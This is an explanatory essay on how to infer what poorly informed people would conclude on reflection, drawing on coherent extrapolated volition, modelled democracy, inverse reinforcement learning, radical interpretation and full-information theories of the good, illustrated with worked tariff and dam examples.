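# Inferring what poorly informed people would conclude on reflection

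## What does it mean to extrapolate a verdict from people who know little?

People vote, answer surveys and sign petitions on many questions they know little about. Some proposals in political philosophy and AI research call for working out what the same people would conclude if they knew more and thought longer, and acting on that instead. This requires going beyond anything the people have said or done, though sometimes only very slightly. Yudkowsky (2004) starts with such a case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what goal to give an extremely powerful AI.

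Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A seems unhelpful, and Yudkowsky explains why in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it and will wish he had picked the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond, and he asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where it was, he would have asked for B.

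We can easily say "he wants box B" here because Fred already has a goal and has stated it. He lacks only one fact, which is about the boxes rather than himself, and he can check it by looking. Strictly speaking, anyone who says that Fred wants box B has imagined a Fred who knows where the diamond is and reported what that Fred would choose. Hardly anyone notices this step because the imagined Fred is so similar to the real one.

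Simple cases of extrapolation quickly lead to harder ones. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's idea, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. That is probably right, but it depends on a guess about why they wanted juice, and a friend who needed it for a cake would rather have nothing.

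Yudkowsky then asks Fred a much harder question: what should the code of a safe and very powerful AI look like? Fred turns out to be a hunter-gatherer from a fictional people who have never heard of artificial intelligence. Beyond a few more facts, he would need whole disciplines, new skills, and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks a crash course would take years and could change Fred in different ways, with each resulting Fred probably writing a different AI. He also wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of these later Freds, who would have rejected so much of what his people believe.

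In this second case, Fred has never wanted anything in particular from AI, so there is no goal to combine with a missing fact. The education that would let him form a view would also change him. His present wishes still rule out some answers. He may not know what a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turns one into paperclips. Wishes like this leave a very large number of possible answers.

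Fred is a *low-information person* with respect to AI, meaning someone who lacks knowledge relevant to the question at hand. The term is not a judgement of his intelligence or the worth of his values, and it applies to nearly everyone on most questions. His *reflective verdict* is what he would conclude after gaining the relevant knowledge and thinking it through. The *modeler* is the person who designs the procedure for inferring that verdict. She works from *behavioral data*, which cover what people choose, how they vote, what they tell survey interviewers, and what they say and write. She must also specify an *idealization*, which is how the person whose verdict counts differs from the actual one, for instance by having more facts, more time or better arguments. *Extrapolation* is the inference from data about the actual person to the verdict of the idealized one.

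Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated verdict to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree on hearing the explanation. At medium distance they would need a long education first, and at long distance they would find the verdict incomprehensible. He allows only short distances between ordinary people, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final. He drops this rule for a genie so powerful that granting a foolish wish would kill the person who made it. That exception removes the main check on whether someone has extrapolated Fred correctly, which is his right to disagree.

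### Why voters don't simply learn more

Most voters have a good reason not to study politics. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, assumed that people act only when the extra return exceeds the extra cost, and that political information takes scarce resources to acquire and absorb. The return is tiny because one vote almost never decides an election. To use made-up numbers, if a victory for the better party is worth $1,000 to a voter and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, finding out which party is better is worth about a tenth of a cent to her and may take several evenings. Economists call this *rational ignorance*. In a book of the same year, excerpted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2017), Downs argued that each voter enjoys the benefits of an informed electorate whether or not he contributes to it, so "he refuses to get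 enough information to discover his true views". Since everyone does the same, Downs concluded, the election does not reflect what people truly consent to.

If ignorance is rational, telling people to read more probably won't cure it. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* (2019), a plain-language case for modeling votes, compares uninformed voting to not recycling, which does little damage if one person does it but a lot if everyone does. It argues that voters owe it to others and themselves to do better. But learning is slow and difficult, and people who try may fail. So the article points UK voters to an online tool that estimates how they would vote if they were informed. Much of the attraction of a modeled verdict is that the model runs on survey answers, so nobody has to study.

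Downs also assumed that each citizen's political tastes are fixed, which may make such verdicts look easier to infer than they are. In his model, those tastes would lead directly to one vote if the citizen had perfect knowledge, and ignorance only hides which vote that is. Every voter is in the same position as Fred in front of the boxes. If learning about politics also changes what people care about, there may be no existing "true view" for the information to uncover.

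### Two proposals

Yudkowsky's own proposal is *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would start from detailed knowledge of people's minds, possibly a complete readout of each brain, work out how they would develop, and act where their wishes agree, with further rules for where they don't. Yudkowsky is wary of programmers who would write their own morality into the AI, since he thinks they deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He therefore treats CEV only as a starting procedure, for finding out what humanity, so extrapolated, would like to run in its place. Arbital adds that CEV is far too difficult to attempt with a first advanced AI. CEV would include everyone alive, even uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, partly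 because leaving out powerless people seems unkind, so it has to extrapolate people in Fred's position. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) casts doubt on whether there is a common volition to find, because it rejects the idea that human ethics rests on a shared core.

*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2022) has a more modest target, elections. Out of concern about uninformed voters, John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, and the philosopher Jason Brennan wants to reserve the vote for citizens who can demonstrate competence. Ahlstrom-Vij would instead let everyone take part. Each citizen would be interviewed about their political preferences and background, and would take a test of political knowledge. A statistical model would then estimate what each of them would have preferred with the same background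 but full marks on the test, and the total of those estimates would decide the election. Such an estimate is an *informed preference*, and the difference between it and what people actually report is an *information effect*. Ahlstrom-Vij describes the proposal as radical and incomplete, and claims only that it deserves further investigation.

Ahlstrom-Vij needs a reason to think that the estimate still belongs to the voter, and he finds it in a case much like the diamond. Someone chooses a policy that cuts immigration because they believe it will help the economy. They then learn that immigration tends to benefit the economy, and they regret the choice. If asked whether they really wanted the cut, they would say no. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this regret makes sense only if they had acted against their real preference, so their real preference must have been the informed one all along. This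 conclusion is plausible for this voter, who cared about the economy before and after and changed only a belief. It is much less clear for a voter who has never worked out what they want from immigration policy. They might form a view by learning, and even regret their old vote, without having held that view when they voted.

### The circularity argument

CEV and modelled democracy both move from what people do without certain knowledge to what they would want with it. There is a general argument that this move cannot rest on the people alone:

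1. A reflective verdict depends on how a person would respond to knowledge they lack.
2. The person's behavior came about without that knowledge.
3. So anyone who infers the verdict from the behavior needs an assumption that links the two.
4. The data do not contain this assumption, and the person's own opinion about it is also uninformed.
5. So the modeler supplies it, and the verdict depends on the modeler.

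The inference is circular because the modeler consults people to learn how knowledge would change their views, but can interpret their answers only by already assuming something about that change.

Premise 1 is close to being true by definition. Premise 2 is a plain fact about low-information people, though they usually still form opinions about things they know little about. Downs noticed that uncertain voters attract persuaders, who can sway them with a one-sided selection of facts even if every fact is true. Behavioral data therefore reflect the persuaders' influence as well as the voters' own values, and someone has to decide which is which. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, raises a related worry that somebody could bias AI systems that adopt society's values by manipulating those values. Yudkowsky more or less asserts premise 3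 himself. People's volition can't be observed directly, so whoever wants to know it must first define a way of extrapolating it.

Most of the dispute is likely to concern premise 4. Suppose a villager knows almost nothing about a planned dam and opposes it. One modeler assumes that he fears floods and would drop his objection on learning that the dam is safe. Another assumes that he loves the river and would object more strongly on learning how much of it would disappear. Both assumptions fit his answer, and a thousand more uninformed objections wouldn't show which is right. A survey will usually include some informed people too, and the modeler may use their answers as a guide. But treating other people's answers as the ones he would give still assumes something about how knowledge would affect his view. That assumption may be good, and evidence can bear on it, for example from people who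 learn about an issue and then answer again. So "the data do not contain it" holds most clearly for records of uninformed behavior, and less clearly for all the data a modeler could collect.

The modeler could also ask the villager what kind of learning he would trust, or whose judgement he would defer to. CEV is similarly meant to extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated". But the villager's opinion about good ways of learning is itself uninformed. If the modeler corrects that opinion for his ignorance, she needs an idealization to correct it with, and then faces the same question about that idealization. If she leaves it uncorrected, she has decided that his uninformed view is good enough on this subject. Yudkowsky concedes that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that the programmers must write a satisfactory definition of volition before anyone can use it to find a better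 one. He thinks different satisfactory definitions might converge on a single endpoint or settle at several. He is fairly relaxed about the second possibility as long as humanity ends up in a "Nice Place to Live", though it seems fair to ask by whose standard it would be nice.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, defends something close to premise 5. Designers of a system that follows society's values have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them before the system starts. They cannot leave these decisions to the system, because how it considers them depends on how they set it up. Baum compares this to votes about who gets to vote, such as those in which men in the United States first granted women the vote. If the designers want idealized views, they must also choose whether the imagined reflection happens alone or in a group,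 how long it lasts, and what to do with any contradictions that remain.

Modelled democracy involves similar choices. Ahlstrom-Vij acknowledges that when a modeller chooses which traits to hold fixed, they are assuming something about what makes people who they are politically. A reader who commented on the Cardiff University article saw a risk of "conceptual gerrymandering", in which an unscrupulous designer could try thousands of versions of the model and keep one that produces the preferred winner, much as party mapmakers do with voting districts.

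### What the data can settle and what they can't

The argument involves two problems. The first is *identification*, or whether the data and stated assumptions single out one answer. Without identification, even unlimited data leave several answers open, as with the villager who is either afraid of floods or fond of the river. The second is choosing which idealization to aim at. A perfect simulator that could show how the villager would vote after any course of education would solve the identification problem. The modeler would still have to decide whether the villager should study with engineers or with families whose land the reservoir would cover, and whether to stop after one year or ten. If those choices led to different votes, the simulator would predict each vote accurately, but its predictions would not determine which one counts as the villager's own verdict.

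CEV and modelled democracy face these problems to different degrees. Yudkowsky assumes an AI that can read minds in great detail, which reduces the identification problem for CEV, although he allows that parts of a person's development may stay unpredictable. Nearly all the remaining difficulty is in choosing the idealization. Ahlstrom-Vij states the main part of his idealization openly, as full marks on a test of political knowledge, so readers can judge whether that is the right aim. His harder task is to show that a survey can reveal what people would say if they had full marks.

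Premise 5 doesn't specify how much of the verdict comes from the modeler. Some dependence on designers is normal in politics, and Ahlstrom-Vij defends himself on this basis, arguing that a critic who demands certainty that a model has missed no source of bias would also have to reject every existing electoral system. In the two-box example, the modeler supplies the diamond's location and Fred supplies everything else. Yudkowsky also imagines the opposite extreme, a process that models Fred being replaced with a potted plant, decodes the waving of the leaves, and labels the result Fred's volition. Any real proposal lies somewhere between these two.

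## What can the choices of uninformed people reveal about their values?

Suppose a government proposes a tariff on imported steel that may save jobs at home but will raise prices. Anna and Ben both support it. In a simple model, each of them puts a weight *w* on jobs, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the remaining 1 − *w* on prices. Each also has a belief *b*, the chance that the tariff will save the jobs. If the price rise counts as a harm of 0.4, a person supports the tariff when

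*w* · *b* > (1 − *w*) · 0.4

Anna cares a lot about jobs (*w* = 0.7) and thinks the tariff has an even chance of saving them (*b* = 0.5), so her left side is 0.35 and her right side is 0.12. Ben cares more about prices (*w* = 0.4), but he is nearly sure the tariff will work (*b* = 0.9), so his left side is 0.36 and his right side is 0.24. Both support the tariff until they learn that the true chance is only 0.2. Anna's left side then drops to 0.14, and she still supports the tariff by a small margin. Ben's drops to 0.08, and he now opposes it.

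A modeler who knows only that Anna and Ben both supported the tariff has identical data on two people who would reach opposite verdicts on reflection. She can still rule out some values of *w*. Anyone with *w* below about 0.29 would oppose the tariff even if they were certain it would save jobs, so Anna and Ben must both care about jobs more than that. But a person who knows the true chance of saving jobs supports the tariff only if *w* is above about 0.67. Supporters between those two figures would change sides once informed, and the modeler can't use their answer to distinguish them from people like Anna, who would still support it.

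Economists and AI researchers have long faced this problem when inferring preferences from decisions, a task AI researchers call *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. Their standard model explains a person's behavior by their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how heavily they discount the future. The model has far more unknowns than behavior can determine. By the survey's formula, observing a person in ten situations with two options each provides ten numbers to estimate 211 unknowns.

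Economists often close this gap by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. In Ben's case, the modeler would assume he knows the chance is 0.2, see that he supports the tariff anyway, and conclude that his *w* is above 0.67. She would mistake his factual error for a strong concern for jobs, and wrongly predict that he will still support the tariff after reading the evidence.

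When people's values are known, their choices can sometimes reveal their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that treated the server's reward as known, as 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With that reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer what servers believed about where to aim. A modeler can't specify a voter's reward in advance like this, because that reward is what the modeler is trying to find.

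### Measuring beliefs separately

Asking Anna and Ben how likely they think the tariff is to work would expose Ben's error, but it wouldn't yet settle either verdict. Given his belief of 0.9, Ben's support shows only that his *w* is above 0.31, and Anna's shows only that hers is above 0.44. Both figures are well below 0.67, so either Anna or Ben might change sides.

The modeler can learn more by asking about several imaginary tariffs with different stated chances of success. Ben would start to support them at a chance of 0.6 and Anna at about 0.17. The formula converts these switching points into weights of 0.4 and 0.7, from which the modeler can calculate their informed verdicts. For a question like this one, an uninformed person's answers can provide most of the information needed for extrapolation. This weakens the circularity argument's claim that the link is missing from the data.

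She has still assumed a lot. If the harm from higher prices were 0.5 instead of 0.4, an informed Anna would oppose the tariff, by 0.15 to 0.14. Ben may not accept the stated chances when he answers, perhaps because he thinks economists always understate them. If neither of them has ever wondered whether other countries would retaliate, they have no belief about it to report. And a month spent reading about steel towns might change *w*, which measuring their current beliefs would not reveal.

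Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop a general version of this remedy for people who rate the behavior of AI systems. In an example they take from an earlier experiment, raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A modeler who attributes the raters' approval to what the hand did will train it to hover, while one who attributes their approval to what they believed they saw will train it to grasp.

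In Lang and Forré's model, a rater scores an outcome by adding up the features she believes it has, each multiplied by how much she likes it. A modeler who knows these beliefs exactly can recover her values up to some ambiguity, which disappears if the beliefs are varied enough to span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that could occur. Suppose Ben has only judged policies that he believed would both save jobs and annoy foreign governments, always in the same proportion. His ratings can't show which of the two he liked. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs this precisely, and offer only a preliminary proposal for approximating them with large AI models.

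It can also be unclear whether a goal counts as a belief. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, distinguishes mental states that report how things are from those that direct action, and argues that many goals do both. "Gather the purple berries" directs action, but it is also a hypothesis about how to stay fed, which experience can correct. Ben's goal "Protect the steel industry" could work the same way. Evidence about tariffs bears on it if it is a hypothesis about how to help workers, but not if he cares about the industry for its own sake. Researchers who survey beliefs and values separately have to classify the goal as one or the other before they ask him about it.

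Some experimental evidence links people's stated preferences to their beliefs. AI companies train their models partly on raters' preferences between outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines what raters believe about the abilities of the AI that will learn from them. In its human study, priming the raters shifted both their beliefs and their preferences. This fits the idea that reported preferences depend on beliefs, though priming could also have changed some preferences directly.

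### The planner and the reward

Even if the modeler knew what Ben would do in every possible situation, including how he would vote after any lecture on tariffs, this information would not be enough to determine his values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They call the complete record of what a person would do the *policy*, and explain it with two unknowns. The *reward* function scores each action in each situation by how well it serves what the person wants. The *planner* is whatever turns that reward into behavior, and it contains all of the person's intelligence, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner and a reward are compatible with Ben if together they produce exactly his policy.

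The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some compatible planner exists. The proof is a planner that produces Ben's policy whatever reward it receives. So his behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward function. An assistant acting for Ben can't rely on caution to avoid serious mistakes either, because whatever it does, he might have a reward function by which its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst one possible.

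Three of the compatible pairs are simple. In one, Ben is fully rational and wants only to do whatever he in fact does, so each action he takes has a reward of 1 and every alternative has a reward of 0. In another, he is perfectly anti-rational, so he hates everything he does and always picks the option he likes least. In the last, he is indifferent to everything, so all rewards are zero, and his planner simply produces his behavior. All three correctly predict every vote he would ever cast.

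Preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule out these silly descriptions of a person, and may well favor them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running a compatible planner on its reward gives Ben's policy, so a program that produces the pair needs only a few more lines to produce the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three silly pairs. The shortest program for each silly pair therefore can't be much longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.

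Favoring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish what Ben wants from the exact opposite. In a sensible account of Ben, he wants steady prices and affordable jobs programs and pursues them with ordinary human failings. If we reverse the sign of every reward in that account, and also make the planner pursue the reverse of what it is given, the two changes cancel out. The behavior stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

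The proof depends on a computer language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the sensible account of Ben takes a single symbol. They also argue, but don't prove, that sensible accounts are longer than the silly ones, because a sensible account must say how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. Separating Ben's values from his errors requires figures for many such effects, and people disagree about which are errors. Even if simplicity is measured by running time as well as length, it doesn't pick out the sensible account, and Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that other measures would help.

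The theorem still allows the modeler to extrapolate Ben if his reflective verdict is simply his vote after a particular lecture, because she already knows how he would vote after every lecture. But she can't tell from his policy whether that vote is an improvement. The policy fits both the sensible account, in which the lecture corrected Ben's error and helped him get what he wants, and the account with the signs reversed, in which it made him better at getting what he hates. CEV and modelled democracy both need the first account, because they claim to serve people's values as well as predict their behavior.

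Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the two descriptions are not so far apart. Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win big, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. These two possible rewards are exact opposites, but each explains her call when paired with a different belief about Bob's hand. Seeing her play when she knows his hand would help, but only if we assume she acts sensibly on that knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and we can't get them from observation alone.

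### Charity toward the person being interpreted

Philosophers had reached a similar problem from the study of language. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his history and what would cause what in his body. From this we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand speakers of an entirely unknown language. If a speaker says something when it rains, the interpreter can guess that it means "it's raining" only by assuming that the speaker believes it is raining.

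Davidson and Lewis both fill the gap with a *principle of charity*. Davidson's interpreter must assume that the speaker is largely rational and has largely true beliefs. Lewis also uses a *rationalization principle*, which requires that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does. Lewis's principle of charity requires that they be the ones we would have in his place, given his life history and the basic values and ways of learning from experience that we share with him.

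Applied to Ben, the rationalization principle excludes the anti-rational and indifferent accounts. It doesn't exclude the account on which he wants to do whatever he does, since any behavior would make perfect sense given that desire. Excluding that account requires charity about his desires, so we don't attribute the desire to him because we wouldn't have it in his place.

The choice between the two versions of charity matters for low-information people. If an interpreter assumes that a person's belief is true on every single question, she repeats the rational expectations mistake and concludes that Ben values jobs very highly. Davidson asks only that beliefs be true on the whole, which allows for errors about tariffs but doesn't identify which beliefs are wrong. Lewis does better because he starts from a person's evidence. If all Ben knows about tariffs comes from steel company advertisements,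 we would probably believe in tariffs too in his place, and we can attribute that error to him without also giving him strange values.

A drawback is that Lewis's interpreter fills in Karl's desires partly from her own, which is close to what the modeler does according to the circularity argument. Lewis later admitted in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had posed the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. If the interpreter also used facts about other people, she could rely less on her own desires, though she would still have to say which of those people Karl resembles.

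Philosophers disagree about how much charity interpretation needs. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) argues that we can attribute beliefs without it. He says that if Davidson were right that interpretation must find people mostly correct, ancient worries about whether the external world exists could never have arisen, which he thinks is absurd. Charity also may not lead to a single answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a tradition, beginning with W. V. Quine, which holds that no interpretation of a person's meanings and beliefs can be uniquely correct.

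The silly accounts of Ben pose little practical threat, though. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. A modeler who refuses to treat Ben as anti-rational is using one of these assumptions, and hardly anyone would accuse her of imposing her politics on him. But charity does little to answer the question she started with, because in their place we might give jobs either Anna's weight or Ben's, and might put the tariff's chances at either 0.5 or 0.9.

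### What later work can and cannot identify

Later researchers mostly accept that some assumption is necessary and study how weak it can be. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 how to recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by observing that person in two environments that work in sufficiently different ways. This is encouraging for asking Ben about several imaginary tariffs. But results like this assume we know how the person pursues their rewards, so they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, who left that open.

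Without such variety, a model can fit the data perfectly and still predict badly. Rawat and Rust describe whole families of rewards that lead to identical behavior in the environment where the data came from, but can lead to different behavior if the effects of people's actions change. A modeler who wants to know what people would do with new knowledge often faces this problem. Some predictions are still the same for every reward that fits the data, and she can rely on those without knowing which reward is right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to an AI system's picture of the world, which behavior reveals only in part. It examines which actions remain possible in new situations given what is still uncertain.

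Other work concerns people who miss something because they aren't paying attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers someone choosing between two options, such as two answers from a chatbot. On a logarithmic scale, the odds of choosing one of them are

*η* + *β* · *Δ*

where *Δ* is how much better that option would seem after careful thought, *β* is how much attention the person gives to the difference, and *η* is any habit or bias that favors one side regardless. Choices reveal only the total. If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and proves that no amount of further choices will separate value from attention and habit.

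Xing also shows that uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most people judge every pair correctly. Suppose A is truly best, B second and C worst. People easily see that B beats C but have more trouble seeing that A beats either of them. The standard statistical model gives each option one score, and B's clear wins over C can raise its score above A's. A public that understands some policies much better than others could produce this pattern.

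The remedies that these papers suggest all bring in something besides choices. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people teach a robot by demonstration. If a person demonstrates a task without regard to how close the robot comes to a vase, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the vase or just wasn't thinking about it. So the robot states in words what it has inferred, and the person can correct it with further demonstrations. A modeler could similarly tell Ben, "You seem to care more about jobs than about prices," and see whether he objects. His answer is more behavioral data and needs the same kind of interpretation as the rest, but it directly addresses what she was guessing at.

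### Is there anything to reveal?

So far we have assumed that Ben has a definite *w* and tried to find it. Many survey answers may not come from anything like it. Three people could support the same tariff in very different conditions.

Ben has settled values and one mistaken belief. Carla has never thought about tariffs and said yes because her neighbor did, but in other disputes she reliably sides with workers over shoppers. She already has a disposition to favor workers, though no question about trade has yet brought it out. Dan has no view of any kind. He said yes because the interviewer was waiting, and he might say no next week.

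Political scientists have argued about how many people are like Dan since *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964). Converse used surveys that had interviewed the same Americans repeatedly between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse proposed that a minority held firm opinions and most of the rest answered more or less at random. He later called such answers *non-attitudes*.

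Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, explained the same instability differently. Survey questions are vague, so a person with a steady opinion may answer the same question differently each time. When he corrected statistically for this kind of error, opinions looked much more stable. But the correction assumes that people have steady opinions, which Converse doubted. Both accounts can fit the same wavering answers, so determining whether someone has an attitude is also an identification problem.

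Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed something between the two. In their account, most people hold several considerations that partly conflict, and they answer a survey question from whichever ones come to mind. One week Dan might think of a cousin who lost a factory job, and the next week he might think of the price of a new car. An earlier question in the same survey can change which one he thinks of. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order changes even what people report about their own values.

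On this account, Dan does have thoughts a modeler could use. She could interview him many times and calculate how often he takes each side. But that would measure how readily each thought occurs to him, whereas he is supposed to reflect on how much weight each one should get. A vivid news story might make him think of the cousin often for a month without making jobs any more important to him. The modeler would have to supply the weights herself, and Dan may not have any for her to discover.

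Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a similar objection to behavioral economics in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Behavioral economists often treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct the preferences people would act on without those errors. Infante et al. argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's wishes, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. For example, a cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He may have made no mistake and just feel more like eating whatever he sees first, so more information, attention and self-control needn't make him consistent.

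Hausman (2016) replied in *On the Econ within* that economists can correct choices that rest on mistakes without believing in an inner agent. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) sets a choice aside only when the person misunderstood the options, and doesn't assume that consistent preferences lie behind the remaining choices. These replies seem right about Ben. He thought the tariff had a 0.9 chance of working when it has a 0.2 chance, and we can correct that mistake without a theory about his inner self. The replies help much less with Dan, who hasn't misunderstood anything in particular. If a model assigns him a firm informed preference, we need some other reason to think the preference is his.

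### Telling the three cases apart

Extrapolation is most reliable for Ben, because he already has the relevant values and needs only a fact corrected. It is riskier for Carla but can still work. Her record in other disputes supports a guess about tariffs, and the guess is more reliable if many different ways of learning about them would lead her to the same answer. If she would favor the tariff after meeting steelworkers and oppose it after meeting carmakers who buy steel, her disposition doesn't settle the question. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer, asked how to write an AI, has the same problem on a far larger scale. There is nothing to extrapolate for Dan yet, because any view he reached on reflection would be one he was forming for the first time.

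The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask again some weeks later, in different words. Ben's answer should hold steady. If Dan's wavers, the modeler can ask several differently worded questions about the same subject and average the answers. Achen's explanation implies that the average should be much steadier than any single answer, since the errors caused by vague questions will partly cancel out. However, a steady answer doesn't prove that someone has settled values, because a person who always repeats their party's position will also answer consistently.

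A better test is to change one fact. Ben's switching point is 0.6, so the modeler can predict that he will still support the tariff if he comes to believe its chance is 0.7 and will drop it at 0.5. If he does both, she has good evidence that her model describes him. She can then present several facts in different orders. If the order changes where he ends up, his view is less settled than she thought. The modeler can also use the other disputes to write down a prediction for Carla before Carla hears anything about trade. She can predict only that Dan will agree with whatever he heard last.

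Response times may help as well. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, and the time it took revealed a little more. Survey firms could record response times cheaply. The bar task had a correct answer, though, and it isn't clear how long someone with no opinion takes to answer a question about tariffs, so Dan might answer faster than the other two.

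Yudkowsky allows for people like Dan in CEV. He calls an extrapolated wish *spread* if it is unpredictable or random, and *muddled* if it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. When there is too much spread or muddle, he wants the AI to stop guessing and leave the matter pending, call a programmer, or shut itself down safely. A survey model could likewise return no estimate for Dan. If it estimates everyone's informed preference with the same formula, Dan's estimate will look as definite as Ben's.

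## Who decides what counts as proper reflection?

Suppose the perfect simulator from the dam example shows that the villager would support the dam after a year with the engineers who designed it, but oppose it after a year with the families who would lose their land. The modeler still has to decide which view counts as the villager's reflective verdict.

Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask what is good for a person. People's current desires can be a poor guide. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that someone may badly want to marry a high school sweetheart who would make her miserable, or have no desire for pineapple only because he has never tasted it. Many philosophers have therefore looked to what people would want if they knew what each option was like, an approach known as a *full-information theory*. Loeb (1995) traces its appeal to two intuitions,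 that a person's good must have something to do with what moves them and that people's motives improve when they understand the facts.

A fully informed person would lack some desires that the rest of us need, such as wanting to look up when a film starts, because they would already know. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Rosati (1995) calls the informed version an *Ideal Advisor*. Roderick Firth had used a similar figure in 1952 to explain moral judgments. His *ideal observer* knows and can vividly imagine all the nonmoral facts, and has no personal stake in the matter. This observer judges for everyone, unlike Railton's advisor, who is an informed version of one particular person.

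CEV resembles these theories but has a more modest purpose. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* notes that a definition of someone's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method for estimating it can be useful without being perfect. Some objections to ideal advisors may therefore matter less to a modeler. But she still needs to know what she is estimating, and her simulator has produced two candidates.

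### Can one advisor take in everything?

Sobel attacked full-information theories in 1994, fifteen years before he defended them against a different objection. One of his examples was a person's possible first kisses. An advisor comparing them has to know what each would be like as a first kiss, but after experiencing one, the advisor can't experience any of the others as a first kiss.

Sobel considered letting the advisor live each possible life in turn, with amnesia in between, and restoring all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike living it, so the advisor might still misjudge it. The process could also drive the advisor insane. And an advisor who had known far better lives might see the actual person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

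Rosati thinks there is a more fundamental problem than memory. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains that choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity would change your tastes, in a way that choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't, because you would be deciding which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to change personality to suit each one, and might have no personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati has found serious difficulties in imagining such an advisor but hasn't shown that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments don't apply to a theory that gives people only as much information as they can take in.

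Although the villager needs to know about only one dam and not every life he could lead, he may still have to compare two very different lives. The dam might turn him from a farmer by a river into a shopkeeper in a new town with electric light. He may need a farmer's attachment to the land to understand what he would lose, and some of a townsman's ambitions to understand what he would gain. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that full-information theories remove limits that help shape our capacity to value things. If so, removing the villager's limits could also remove some of his capacity to value what the dam would change.

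Even a coherent advisor might have no authority over the actual person. Rosati argues that understanding some options takes emotional capacities that this person lacks. Someone without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of himself would want, just as an imaginary chocolate lover's preference gives someone who hates chocolate no reason to order chocolate pie. Rosati also objects that these theories identify people with their current motives, although people can have ideals about what they would like to become. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies that such ideals can be among a person's motives. This reply only helps with people who have the relevant ideal, such as someone who wishes he were kinder.

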